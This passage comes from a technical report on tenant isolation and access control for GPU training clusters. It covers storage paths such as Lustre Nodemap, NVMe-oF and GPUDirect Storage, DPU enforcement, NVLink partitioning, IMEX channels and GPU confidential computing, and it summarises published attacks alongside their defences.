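A fixed wait is safe only if everything shuts down on time. If a node loses contact with the Kubernetes control plane, its pods can keep running because the node never receives the order to stop them. According to Flux's designers, removing a CXI service can also take several minutes of retries in rare cases, while the card tries to finish its operations. Their design doesn't allow the VNI to be reused until the removal succeeds, and Flux takes the node out of service if removal keeps failing. This is safer than a timer because it checks that the card has removed the service.

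The plugin deletes a pod's CXI service when the pod ends, but if the plugin is unavailable at that moment, the service stays on the card. Linux can later give the same namespace number to another container, which might then inherit the old permission. An operator should regularly look for CXI services whose pods no longer exist.

### Ending access while a job runs

The driver checks a program only when the program opens an endpoint. As with plain RDMA, traffic therefore continues after an administrator withdraws the user's access. The card keeps adding the same VNI to the packets, and the switch keeps passing them.

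Removing the CXI service doesn't appear to be a way to cut off a running program. The driver can reject the removal because the service is busy, and Nordby's code for Slurm then waits a second and retries, up to a set number of times. Slurm removes the service during cleanup, after the program has ended.

The administrator therefore has to delete the job so that Kubernetes stops its processes. A pod that doesn't exit after the first stop signal can keep running for up to 30 seconds, long enough for one 200 Gb/s card to send 750 gigabytes. The administrator can shorten this by having Kubernetes kill the pods immediately. Both methods depend on software on the node to stop the processes, and an attacker with root on that node could prevent this.

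If a node is compromised, it is better to block it at the switch. An administrator could change the filter on the node's port to exclude the job's VNI, or shut the port down. The filter must stay in place, because Walker and colleagues describe deleting a filter as removing the enforcement. An operator could automate this by connecting the VNI service to the fabric manager and giving each job its own filter, but would first need to measure how quickly a change takes effect on a busy network.

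## Storage gateways and the direct paths around them

A virtual network determines which storage servers a job can reach, but not which files it may open. To keep one project's training data away from another project, some component has to link each storage request to a person, a job or at least a tenant. The operator can put that component in front of the storage system, on the storage servers, or on the client side.

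### Gateway, server and client

A storage gateway receives every request, checks it and forwards it to the servers that hold the data. If clients have no other route to those servers, the gateway does well on all four questions. All traffic passes through it, it can require a login, it can refuse the next request as soon as the policy changes, and users cannot run programs on it. Its weakness is capacity, because it has to carry all the data.

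The storage servers together have more capacity than a gateway, and no request can bypass them, but they rely on the client for information about the user. A check on the host can use more detail because the kernel can identify the process that made the request, though a tenant with root can remove the check. A check on a DPU also runs on the client side, but the tenant can't reach it.

The kind of storage also matters. A parallel file system such as Lustre spreads files over many servers, and its requests carry a Linux user number. An object store holds data as named objects, which programs usually fetch through a web interface modelled on Amazon's S3. NVMe over Fabrics (NVMe-oF) lets a node use a remote solid-state drive as if it were its own. Its requests contain block addresses, with no mention of files or users. The check therefore has different facts to work with in each case:

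| Place of the check | Parallel file system | Object store | NVMe over Fabrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The user's login to the gateway | A signature on each request | The client's address, or a secret it proves it holds |
| Storage server | The client's address or tenant key, plus a user number | A signature on each request, or a login at the start | The client's address, or a secret it proves it holds |
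| Host | The kernel's record of the process's user | The access key the program holds | The kernel's record of the process's user |
| DPU | The host it is attached to, or a process it finds in host memory | The same | The same |

### Reported user numbers and verified credentials

Many file servers accept the user identity a client sends without verifying it. In the traditional mode of NFS, the standard Unix protocol for sharing files, the node's kernel puts a user number in each request and the server applies file permissions to that number. Anyone with root on the node can send any number. NFS also has a Kerberos mode, in which users get tickets from a central login service and the file server verifies those tickets. Someone with root on a node can then impersonate only the users whose tickets are on that node.

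Lustre can work in either way, and it adds a layer for tenants called Nodemap. According to *Changing nodemap membership paradigms* (Buisson, 2025), the server identifies a client's tenant from its network address once, when the client connects. It then translates the client's user numbers into a range reserved for that tenant. For example, a tenant's numbers from 0 to 99,999 might become 100,000 to 199,999 on the file system (The Lustre Collective, *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud in 2026*, 2026). A tenant with root can still pretend to be user 500, but the server treats that as user 100,500, who belongs to the same tenant. Each tenant also sees only its own directory. Forged user numbers therefore expose a tenant's members to each other, but not to other tenants.

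This works only if the address is genuine. Buisson gives two ways to ensure that: deny users root on the clients, or require Kerberos or a secret key that the tenant's machines share. A client that takes another tenant's address then fails because it lacks the key. Slides on a Cambridge system, published by Lustre (2024), describe a server that lets a client mount a tenant's directory only if both the address and the key match.

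Lustre's shared keys authenticate nodes, not users, as HPCwire's *Securing Lustre* (2016) reported when developers were adding them. That is enough for a cloud provider, because the subject it needs to authenticate is the tenant. A company that wants to separate its own researchers needs Kerberos or has to make sure none of them gets root.

Tenants are harder to isolate when they share a node. In Lustre 2.17, strong authentication is optional and a client can belong to only one tenant. On a Kubernetes cluster with shared nodes, a storage plugin mounts the right directory in each container, and The Lustre Collective describes isolation in this setup as "fully dependent" on Kubernetes and container security. Buisson's proposed change would identify tenants by key instead of address, so one node could hold separate mounts for several tenants. The Lustre Collective lists this change among the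 improvements for version 2.18 and later. The keys would still be on the node, so a user who escaped from a container and gained root could probably take all of them.

In Buisson's Lustre example, a session authenticated with a key expires after one week (604,800 seconds). To remove a tenant sooner, an administrator unloads its key from every server and deletes its Nodemap entry.

S3-style object stores are closer to NIST's model. Each request names an access key and carries a signature computed with that key's secret. The server checks the signature on every request, so disabling the key stops the next one, and there is no user number to forge. However, anyone who copies the secret from the program that holds it can also sign requests.

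NVMe-oF gives a storage server the least information for deciding access. According to Taranov and colleagues, the server can filter clients by IP address or require a login in which each side proves it holds a secret. The login authenticates the connection but not the requests that follow. The server can restrict a client to certain drives or parts of drives, but file permissions exist only in the client's own file system. Root on the client can read every block allocated to that client, so tenants should not share an allocation.

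### A 14-terabyte checkpoint

Suppose the training job's model has a trillion parameters. A common training method keeps 14 bytes for each: 2 for the working value, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for two running averages that guide the next update. A checkpoint is then 14 terabytes, which takes 140 seconds to pass through a gateway at 100 gigabytes a second, or 14 seconds at a terabyte a second.

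GPUs sit idle while a job writes a multi-terabyte checkpoint, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA SCADA Puts Storage Control on the GPU as cuFile Goes Open Source* (2026). Lablup's cluster saved checkpoints about 9.5 times a day. At that rate, the job would sit idle for 22 minutes a day using the gateway and about two using the faster route. With 512 GPUs, losing 22 minutes a day wastes as much GPU time as leaving nearly eight switched off. Jobs can avoid some of this idle time by writing checkpoints in the background while training continues. But after a failure, the job has to wait for the full 14 terabytes to load.

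An operator can add gateways, but the number needed grows quickly. If each of the 64 nodes has one 200 Gb/s storage port, together they can send 1.6 terabytes a second, enough to fill 16 gateways. Zhu and colleagues report that 3FS, the file system of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has read about 7.3 terabytes a second from 180 storage servers. Carrying that would take 73 gateways, which amounts to a second storage cluster.

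Operators therefore keep the permission check off the data path. In a parallel file system, the client sends a request to open a file to a metadata server, which checks the permissions and returns a layout listing the storage servers that hold each part of the file. The client then exchanges data with those servers directly. The metadata server handles only a few small messages per file, and the 14 terabytes never pass through it.

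The storage servers can still check which tenant is calling because Lustre runs Nodemap on both the data servers and the metadata servers (Lustre Wiki). But a user's permission for a file is usually decided when the file opens, so a job can generally keep reading an open file after the user loses access. To stop this, the administrator has to kill the job or cut off its nodes. *Lustre Nodemap Update* (Vef, 2025) lists banning individual clients as a current Nodemap feature.

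### GPUDirect Storage step by step

The direct path can also skip the node's main memory. Normally the CPU reads data into a temporary buffer there and then copies it to the GPU. GPUDirect Storage removes the buffer. NVIDIA (2024) describes the process, which for a read works as follows:

1. The program opens the file through the kernel in the ordinary way.
2. It registers the open file with cuFile, NVIDIA's library for these transfers, and sets aside a buffer in GPU memory.
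3. It calls cuFile with the file, the position in the file, the amount to read and the buffer's address.
4. The library decides whether a direct transfer is possible. If so, it calls nvidia-fs, a driver in the kernel.
5. The driver sends the request through the kernel's normal file-system code. That code cannot handle GPU addresses, so placeholder addresses in main memory stand in for them.
6. The storage driver asks nvidia-fs for the real GPU addresses and gives them to the drive or network card.
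7. The drive or card moves the data straight into GPU memory and reports that it has finished.

With GPUDirect Storage, only the data takes the direct path, and the kernel still handles each request. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect Storage Design Guide* (2025) states that the technique relies on the CPU to specify what to access. Gradient exchange by RDMA, by contrast, leaves the kernel out of every transfer.

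Most access checks therefore still work. The kernel and the file server check permissions when the program opens the file. The server can apply its tenant rules to the requests, and a DPU or switch can apply its rules to the packets. But the operator can't use tools that work on the data in main memory, such as a virus scanner or the kernel's disk encryption. *sNVMe-oF* (Chrapek, Orenbach and colleagues, 2025) points out that Linux's standard encryption and integrity layers, which run in the kernel, prevent the use of GPUDirect Storage.

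NVIDIA describes a second workflow for storage products that use RDMA from outside the kernel. The cuFile library obtains memory keys for the GPU buffer and can pass them directly to the storage vendor's library. Individual requests may then bypass the kernel, which makes the storage server's checks more important. The compute node must also trust the storage server, because a server with a valid key could write unwanted data into the buffer.

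An operator who needs to inspect data in main memory cannot easily rely on disabling the direct path. The library falls back to ordinary copying when the nvidia-fs driver is missing, so withholding the driver used to block the direct path. But *How to enable GPU Direct Storage (GDS) with P2PDMA*, a question on NVIDIA's developer forum, quotes documentation for a mode available since CUDA 12.8 that does not need the driver. Users can also select ordinary copying in a settings file, but an operator cannot enforce a setting that users control. It seems safer to inspect the data on the storage server or a DPU, where it has to pass on either path.

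### Requests that start on the GPU

NVIDIA's newer SCADA framework removes the CPU from storage requests. GPU threads issue the reads themselves, which suits programs that need huge numbers of small pieces of data, such as vector database searches. *Storage Implications for the New Generation of AI Apps* (Newburn, 2025) puts the number of requests in progress at about 100 when a CPU starts them and about 100,000 when a GPU does. In a demonstration described by StorageReview, three GPUs made 230 million reads a second from 44 drives. At that rate, a single software checker would have about 4 nanoseconds to approve each read, which is far too little.

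StorageReview expects large sequential transfers, including checkpoints, to stay with cuFile, so the training job doesn't need SCADA, though a cluster that also serves models might. *NVMe TPAR 4217 LBA Range Access Control* (Kulkarni, 2026) compares the two designs in a diagram. In the CPU version, the operating system is a trusted entity between the program and the drive. In the GPU version, that position is labeled "No Trusted Entity".

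Kulkarni, of NVIDIA, proposes moving the check to the drive. The drive would keep a list of block ranges and the clients allowed to use them, and refuse requests outside a client's range. These locks would cover megabytes to terabytes, last from seconds to months, and take microseconds to grant or release. One proposed use is pNFS, a version of NFS in which clients transfer data directly after a server gives them a layout. Each layout would include locks on the blocks it covers, so the drive would enforce the file server's decision. This would fix the weakness of checking only metadata, and an administrator could end access by releasing the lock.

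It is still a proposal for the NVMe standard. For now, a separate privileged component configures protected access between each application and its approved storage once, at setup, according to NVIDIA's *As AI Increases Demands on Memory, Storage Steps Up* (August 2026).

### NeVerMore and its proposed fixes

NVMe-oF often runs over RDMA and inherits its weak identification of senders. In the 2022 study *NeVerMore*, Taranov and colleagues showed that ordinary users could insert packets into RDMA connections on a shared network card. They also built attacks that fake congestion to slow a card down, force a disconnection, or use up the available connections. From these four RDMA attacks and earlier work, they derived seven attacks on NVMe-oF. Some interrupted storage, and others forged requests or corrupted data.

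They tested two common implementations, the Linux kernel's and SPDK, a storage toolkit that runs outside the kernel. In both, a user without administrator rights could change blocks on a remote drive regardless of file permissions. The kernel version resisted memory corruption better because it opened memory to RDMA only briefly, while SPDK kept the same memory open under a single key.

The NVMe login stopped none of the attacks, because it checks a connection only at the start. IPsec blocked nearly all the attacks from other machines, but none of those a user on the same machine could launch, because that user's packets went through the same encrypted link.

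Taranov and colleagues proposed authentication codes on each storage message and its data. They wanted SPDK to stop opening the server's memory to remote access and to close memory after each transfer. They also asked RDMA vendors for a secure transport and stricter handling of disconnection requests. They informed Mellanox (now part of NVIDIA), Broadcom, Intel and the NVMe working group before submitting the paper.

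Chrapek and colleagues report that NVMe-oF has since added protection through TLS or IPsec, but TLS does not cover RDMA, and IPsec was already part of the 2022 tests. It is less clear from public accounts whether SPDK and the card vendors adopted the narrower fixes. The local attacks pose little risk to the training job because no other user shares its nodes, but an operator of shared nodes should not assume that a storage login prevents them.

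Chrapek and colleagues' own design does not trust the storage system at all. A BlueField-3 on the client side encrypts each block and stores a check value in spare space beside it. A service on the storage side manages a tree of hashes, after the client side has verified the service's software. The tree detects when someone has put back old data, such as an attacker replacing a training job's latest checkpoint with last week's. Performance fell by only 2 per cent in the best cases, which included a training test. Doing similar work in the host's kernel cut throughput by up to half and took more than 80 per cent of the CPU.

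### An object-store client on a DPU

Taranov and colleagues noted one defence that existed in 2022, which was to have a BlueField DPU present remote storage to the host as a local drive. The host then never shares an RDMA driver with the storage connection, so local users can't attack the connection through that driver.

Zhu and colleagues applied a related idea to object storage in 2025. They moved the client of DAOS, a fast object store for supercomputers, from the host to a BlueField-3 DPU and left the storage server's engine unchanged. The control channel and the RDMA data connection both end on the DPU, so a tenant with root on the host should have no storage memory keys to steal. The DPU could also give each tenant separate connections and a speed limit.

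They compared the DPU with an ordinary server running the same client:

| Test | Server | BlueField-3 |
|---|---|---|
| RDMA, large blocks, one drive | About 6.4 GiB/s | About 6.4 GiB/s |
| RDMA, large blocks, four drives | 10 to 11 GiB/s | 10 to 11 GiB/s |
| RDMA, small requests | Baseline | 20 to 40 per cent fewer per second |
| TCP, large reads, one drive | 5 to 6 GiB/s | 1.6 to 3.1 GiB/s |
| TCP, small requests | 400,000 to 600,000 per second | 180,000 to 230,000 per second |

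For checkpoints, which consist of large blocks, the DPU doesn't appear to slow transfers as long as the connection uses RDMA. The four-drive result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test network's 100 Gb/s switch could carry only 11.6 GiB/s (a GiB is about 1.07 gigabytes), while the same drives delivered 20 to 22 GiB/s when a program read them locally. The test shows that the DPU can fill a 100 Gb/s link, but the training job's storage ports are twice as fast.

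The data also stopped in the DPU's own memory, and Zhu and colleagues left the final transfer into the GPU for future work. They argued for better isolation between tenants but did not test it, so their measurements support claims about the design's speed but not its security.

### DOCA SNAP and DOCA Vault

NVIDIA sells this kind of storage emulation as DOCA SNAP. The host uses a standard driver for what looks like a local drive or file system, and the DPU turns each request into network traffic. NVIDIA's *DOCA SNAP Virtio-fs Service Guide* says the file-system version fully isolates the host's driver from the network file system mounted on the DPU. The host never holds the credentials for that file system, so the operator can change or revoke them without the tenant's help.

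DOCA Vault adds an access decision for each file request. According to NVIDIA, SNAP intercepts the request before the file is accessed, and Argus, the service that reads the host's memory, identifies the process that made it. Vault then checks the process, the file and the action (open, read or write) against a policy, and allows or blocks the request. An operator could let the training program read a dataset but stop a command shell on the same node from copying it, even if both run under the same user account.

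This is the finest-grained check in the storage path, and it avoids the gateway's bottleneck because every node has its own DPU. If each DPU reached NVIDIA's stated maximum of 800 Gb/s, the job's 64 DPUs could together check 6.4 terabytes a second, and the storage servers would probably limit throughput instead.

NVIDIA says Vault keeps enforcing policy even if the host's operating system is compromised. That is plausible for intercepting requests, which happens on the DPU, but doubtful for identifying the process, which relies on Argus and so depends on the host's kernel. An attacker with root could also take over the approved training program, and Vault would then allow the attacker's requests, though only for files that program may use.

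Newburn (2022) sketched a source of identity that does not depend on the host. In his slides, DPUs sit between the nodes and the file server, and the scheduler supplies a record of which users have which nodes. A DPU with that record could reject a request if its user number belonged to someone with no job on the node. On the training job's nodes, the DPU would accept only one user number, so root could gain nothing by forging another.

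All of this fails if the host has a second route to storage. A tenant who can reach the file servers through a back-end network card could mount the file system directly and bypass the DPU, so the operator has to block that route in the switches or have the servers accept connections only from DPUs.

The file-system products are also young. NVIDIA labels the SNAP file-system service as beta in DOCA 3.3, and the *DOCA SNAP Virtio-fs Application Guide* lists a version that connects to NFS servers as alpha. NVIDIA describes Vault without giving test results or explaining whether its checks work with GPUDirect Storage. An operator choosing today would do better to start with tenant keys on the storage servers, which cover every client whether or not it has a DPU, and add Vault later for datasets that need rules about individual programs.

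## Direct transfers between GPUs inside a node or rack

Two GPUs can exchange data by three routes without first copying it into the host's main memory. GPUDirect RDMA sends the data through a network card to a GPU in another node. PCIe peer-to-peer sends it over PCI Express (PCIe), the internal bus that links a node's processor, GPUs and network cards. NVLink uses separate links and switch chips that join the GPUs of one node or, in newer machines, of a whole rack. Of the three, only GPUDirect RDMA sends data through the network cards and switches where an operator can enforce network policy.

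### The route of each transfer

For a GPUDirect RDMA write, the program registers a buffer in GPU memory with the network card. The GPU driver holds the buffer in place and gives the card PCIe addresses for it. The card reads the data from the GPU and sends it as packets, and the card at the other end writes it into the other GPU's memory. No host software handles the data, but every packet still leaves through a card and crosses a switch. Card rules, partition keys and encryption in the card therefore work as they do for other RDMA traffic. On Grace Blackwell machines, NVIDIA's Data Direct feature enables the link between the GPU and a ConnectX-8 card, and the same checks apply.

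In a PCIe peer-to-peer transfer, one GPU writes to an address the system has assigned to another GPU in the node. If both GPUs are on the same PCIe switch, the switch can forward the data between them without sending it through the processor or a network card. The GPUs in the training job's nodes rarely need this route to reach each other because they have NVLink, but transfers between a GPU and its network card are also PCIe peer transfers.

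NVLink carries the most data. The H100 server used in the security study *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) has eight GPUs, each connected to four NVSwitch chips that pass data between the GPUs. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 connects a whole rack in this way, with nine NVLink switches joining 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays. A program can read or write another GPU's memory directly, at up to 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. Traffic that leaves the rack typically drops to 50 gigabytes per second per GPU, according to NVIDIA.

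### Page tables, the IOMMU and PCIe access control

When a GPU program reads or writes memory, the GPU's memory hardware uses page tables to translate the program's virtual addresses into physical ones. The driver on the host sets up separate tables for each process. If a process has permission to use another GPU's memory, the driver adds entries for that memory to the process's tables. In NIST's terms, the driver acts as a policy administrator and the memory hardware as an enforcement point. As with RDMA, one decision at setup covers many transfers.

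Separating tenants is harder when they share a single GPU. In *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, Wang and Oswald (2024) consider NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which runs several programs on a GPU at once, unsuitable for multiple tenants. Multi-Instance GPU instead gives each user a separate share of the processor cores, memory and cache.

The IOMMU translates addresses for devices that access the host's memory. If a GPU requests an address that the operating system has not mapped for it, the IOMMU blocks the request. The IOMMU does not affect NVLink traffic between GPUs, which does not cross the host's memory system.

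The IOMMU also can't check transfers that go directly from one device to another through a PCIe switch. PCIe's Access Control Services (ACS) can make the switch send these transfers up to the processor, where the IOMMU can check them. This longer route is slower, so operators of bare-metal GPU servers often turn ACS off. A host that assigns its devices to different tenants' virtual machines needs ACS on, because otherwise one tenant's GPU might write to another tenant's device.

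### GPUBreach and the trusted GPU

Page tables can fail even when the driver sets them up correctly. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) exploited Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips where intensive access to one row of cells can flip bits in a neighbouring row. The GPU stores its page tables in its own memory, so flipped bits in them can change what a program can reach. A program without special privileges gained read and write access to the GPU's entire memory, including other users' data. In one test, it recovered a private encryption key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges.

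The compromised GPU could also request host memory. Without an IOMMU, it can reach all of the host's memory. An IOMMU limits the GPU to the areas that the driver has set aside for communicating with it, but Lin and colleagues still obtained root on the host under that restriction.

They succeeded because the driver uses some of the values that the GPU writes in those areas as sizes and positions in its own memory, without first checking that they are valid. The driver's design assumes that only trusted parts of the GPU write there, so a compromised GPU can pass invalid values to software that runs with the kernel's privileges. The IOMMU cannot prevent this, because it checks which addresses a device uses, not whether the data is valid. Lin and colleagues recommend that the driver treat everything from the GPU as untrusted and check it before use.

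The full attack ran on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, with error correction turned off. Turning it on would have stopped the attack as demonstrated, but would have slowed the GPU by up to 10 per cent and used about 6 per cent of its memory. Other researchers have defeated error correction on ordinary server memory. The training job's B200 GPUs use a different kind of memory, on which Lin and colleagues knew of no successful Rowhammer attack. But the weakness in the driver does not depend on the GPU model, so it would matter if someone found another way to take over a GPU.

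### Dividing an NVLink domain

An NVLink domain is the set of nodes that can communicate over NVLink. NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* says that the default partition lets all the GPUs in the domain communicate. An administrator can replace it with smaller partitions, and NVIDIA states that GPUs in different partitions have no communication path. This restriction applies only to NVLink, so the operator still has to separate tenants on the back-end network and in storage.

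NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* includes an example of splitting a rack in half. The administrator logs in to the leading NVLink switch, deletes the default partition, creates two new ones and assigns 36 GPUs to each. The GPUs then need a reset before they report the right partition. NVIDIA warns that such changes disrupt running work and advises making them during a maintenance window. It also suggests that many sites don't need partitions, because schedulers and drivers often provide enough isolation.

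Cloud providers can automate the assignment of GPUs to partitions. NVIDIA's guide *NVLink Partitioning* describes how Infra Controller does this. A tenant chooses a logical partition for each GPU when requesting a server. As with InfiniBand partitions, a background program applies these choices every 60 seconds by default and clears them before a released server goes to another tenant.

The connection to the switches' management software needs protection too. One of the guide's setup examples turns off certificate verification, although the guide describes that setting as meant for development. Copying the example would make it easier for an intruder on the management network to impersonate the software that controls the partitions.

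### How Slurm and Kubernetes assign access

Slurm and Kubernetes mostly place jobs in existing NVLink partitions. Slurm treats each partition as a block of nodes and by default keeps a job within one block if it fits, according to NVIDIA's *Running AI Workloads on Rack-Scale Supercomputers*. In Kubernetes, a label on each node identifies its partition, and a job can require all its pods to run on nodes with the same label.

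Jobs that share a partition need another way to keep their memory apart. NVIDIA's Internode Memory Exchange Service (IMEX) controls the sharing of GPU memory between nodes in four steps:

1. A program on one tray asks the driver to export a region of GPU memory and receives a handle for it.
2. A program on another tray uses the handle to ask its own driver to import the memory.
3. The IMEX services on the two nodes coordinate the exchange over ordinary TCP connections. The drivers allow it only if both programs have access to the same IMEX channel, a numbered device file.
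4. Once the import succeeds, the GPUs exchange data over NVLink.

The control path therefore crosses an ordinary network even though the data path does not. A firewall or DPU on that network could block IMEX messages between two tenants' nodes, which should prevent new imports, but it could not stop transfers through memory the programs have already shared.

A Slurm plugin gives each job its own IMEX channel. The operator can run IMEX across the whole cluster or start it for each job, according to NVIDIA's *Slurm Workload Management*. AWS requires jobs on its rack-scale machines to reserve their nodes exclusively, because restarting IMEX for one job would disrupt any other job on those nodes.

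Manual setup is easy to get wrong. NVIDIA's *IMEX Channels* explains that the driver uses the lowest-numbered channel a user can open. If two users have private channels 1 and 2 but can also open channel 0, the driver uses channel 0 for both and they lose their isolation. Removing their access to channel 0 fixes this.

Kubernetes organises channels through an object called a ComputeDomain, which represents the nodes of one job. By default, the NVIDIA driver for Kubernetes starts a separate group of IMEX services for each ComputeDomain and removes it when the job ends. This keeps a failure in one job from affecting the others, but it can waste GPUs because a node can belong to only one ComputeDomain. In NVIDIA's example, a job with six GPUs makes 2 to 18 additional GPUs unavailable to other ComputeDomains, depending on how many trays the job spans.

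Operators can now let ComputeDomains share long-lived IMEX services instead. Kubernetes' *ComputeDomains* warns that if the operator runs these services on the hosts, jobs in the same IMEX domain all use channel 0 by default. An alpha feature, channel reservations, gives each ComputeDomain its own channels. A controller has to approve each claim before the pod receives a channel, much as a policy administrator issues a credential. It can approve about 50 to 100 pods a second, so a job with 128 pods would wait one to three seconds.

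NVIDIA promises isolation only from pods that are outside the ComputeDomain and in a different Kubernetes namespace, so two tenants in the same namespace should not rely on it.

### Which controls survive root

A tenant with root on a bare-metal tray controls the driver and can create the device file for any IMEX channel with the command NVIDIA gives administrators. IMEX channels therefore do not safely separate tenants who have root, though they can separate researchers who lack it.

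| Control | What it limits | Who sets it | Can root on a bare-metal node change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU page tables | Memory that a GPU program can reach | GPU driver | Yes |
| IOMMU | Host memory that a device can reach | Operating system | Yes |
| PCIe access control | Direct transfers between devices in the node | Firmware or operating system | Yes |
| IMEX channels | GPU memory that programs on different nodes can share | Scheduler or administrator, through the GPU driver | Yes |
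| NVLink partitions | GPUs that can communicate over NVLink | Management software on the NVLink switches | No, unless the tenant can reach that software |

In a virtual machine, the host's hypervisor controls the IOMMU and PCIe settings, so a tenant with root inside the machine cannot change them.

### The training job on rack-scale hardware

On the training job's original 64 nodes, each node has its own NVLink domain of eight GPUs, and the job shares none of these domains. If the job moved to GB200 racks, where each tray has four GPUs, its 512 GPUs would fill 128 trays. NVIDIA recommends that users ask Slurm for groups of 16 trays instead of the full 18, so that a broken tray doesn't make a rack unusable. The job would then use 64 GPUs in each of eight racks, leaving eight free per rack.

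The operator has three options for the spare GPUs. Leaving them idle is simplest but wastes 64 of the 576 GPUs, or 11 per cent. Another job could use them in the default partition, with IMEX channels to keep the two jobs apart. The third option is to create one partition of 64 GPUs and another of eight. This would protect the training job from a tenant with root, but the GPUs would need resets whenever the division changed.

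The last option suits a provider that rents trays for months, and shared partitions suit a company that runs many short jobs for its own staff. NVIDIA similarly argues for IMEX by saying that fixed partitions would drastically reduce how much of the hardware a site can use.

### Attestation and encrypted transfers

All of these controls protect an operator's machines or tenants from a program. GPU confidential computing also protects a tenant from the operator, or from an intruder who has taken over the host. The tenant's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts. The GPU becomes part of the same protected environment after it passes attestation, a check of its identity and firmware:

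1. The GPU holds a unique key that NVIDIA built into the chip, from which it derives a second key for signing reports.
2. It produces a signed report with measurements of its firmware and configuration.
3. A verifier checks the signature, makes sure that NVIDIA has not revoked the certificates behind it, and compares the measurements with approved values.
4. If everything matches, the tenant can start using the GPU and release secrets to the virtual machine, such as the key to an encrypted model.

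Attestation gives a policy engine much better evidence about a machine's condition than Slurm's check of memory and processor counts. But according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, it typically happens once, at startup, so it cannot show that the tenant's program is still behaving properly a week later.

After attestation, the GPU still can't read the virtual machine's private memory directly. The sender encrypts the data and places it in a shared staging area, and the receiver copies it out and decrypts it. A firewall in the GPU also keeps the host away from protected GPU memory and most control registers. Gu and colleagues tried to read every register address and found that turning on confidential computing cut the share that returned non-zero data from 7.94 per cent to 0.02 per cent. The purpose of many of the 1,042 addresses that still returned non-zero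 data is not public.

Gu and colleagues found that most large transfers and commands are protected, but some of the surrounding information is not. A hostile host could see when certain commands run and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. It could also tamper with the signal that the GPU has finished erasing memory. They reported these weaknesses to NVIDIA. Their experiments used a single GPU, and much of NVIDIA's software is closed, so they could not confirm how it protects programs and user data.

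### Coverage across several GPUs

Support for several GPUs differs between hardware generations:

| Hardware and mode | GPUs in one confidential virtual machine | Transfers between host and GPU | Transfers over NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, single-GPU mode | 1 | Encrypted | Not used |
| H100 and H200, Protected PCIe mode | 8 | Encrypted | Not encrypted |
| B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

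Protected PCIe mode attests the four NVSwitch chips as well as the GPUs, but NVIDIA says it leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted to improve performance. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on its developer forum, NVIDIA confirms that a physical attack could expose this traffic, though the attacker might struggle to find equipment that can decode it. The B200 and B300 have hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* NVIDIA also supports confidential computing on its newer Rubin platform.

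NVIDIA measured how much confidential computing slowed a B300 system running a language model with 397 billion parameters. Throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, depending on request length and how many requests the system handled at once. At one byte per parameter, the model is too large for one B300's memory, so the test probably included NVLink traffic. The model was answering requests, not training. If the training job slowed by the same percentage, it would lose the work of about 5 to 38 of its 512 GPUs.

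The loss could well be larger, because the training job also has to send gradients between nodes. The firewall that protects GPU memory from the host should also block direct access by a network card. The GPU would then have to encrypt the gradients and copy them to unprotected memory before the card could send them. NVIDIA's measurements do not cover this extra work.

Newer hardware protocols are meant to remove the staging area. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how a processor and GPU can establish trust, encrypt the PCIe link between them and then let the GPU use the virtual machine's memory directly. The processor, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support this. The IOMMU would still restrict the GPU to its own virtual machine's memory. Gu and colleagues report that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still relied on staging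 areas with NVIDIA's version 590 driver, and that the first Linux support for the new approach arrived in February 2026.

### Enforcement at the edge of the partition

NVLink partitioning enforces isolation between partitions but not within one. The switches control every NVLink path between trays, and someone with root access to a tray cannot change the switches' settings. If each partition has one tenant, the partition also identifies the tenant. Changing a partition disrupts the work in it, so the operator can do this to remove a tenant but not to re-evaluate a healthy job every few minutes.

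The partition is therefore the implicit trust zone for a tenant with root, even if the operator gives the tenant's jobs separate IMEX channels. A smaller partition limits the damage from a compromised tray, but it doesn't add a check between the trays that remain.

Attestation verifies the machines that enter the zone, and encryption protects their traffic from eavesdropping and tampering on the links. Neither checks whether one GPU should be reading another's memory, so a hijacked process can still read that memory, as it can with encrypted RDMA.

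Attestation becomes part of enforcement when access to something valuable depends on it. An operator could encrypt the training data and release the key only to nodes that pass attestation, which would stop an altered GPU from joining the job. Taking the key back later is harder because the node has already used it. With a 24-hour limit on jobs, each restart could include a new attestation, so the evidence would never be much more than a day old.

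The operator can stop a hijacked process already inside the partition by killing the job, but this depends on software on the node. Removing the tray's GPUs from the partition does not, but Infra Controller may take up to 60 seconds to start the change, long enough for one GPU to send 54 terabytes over NVLink. In an emergency, cutting the tray's power through its separate management controller is probably faster, and an attacker with root on the tray's operating system should not be able to prevent it if the operator has locked down the controller.
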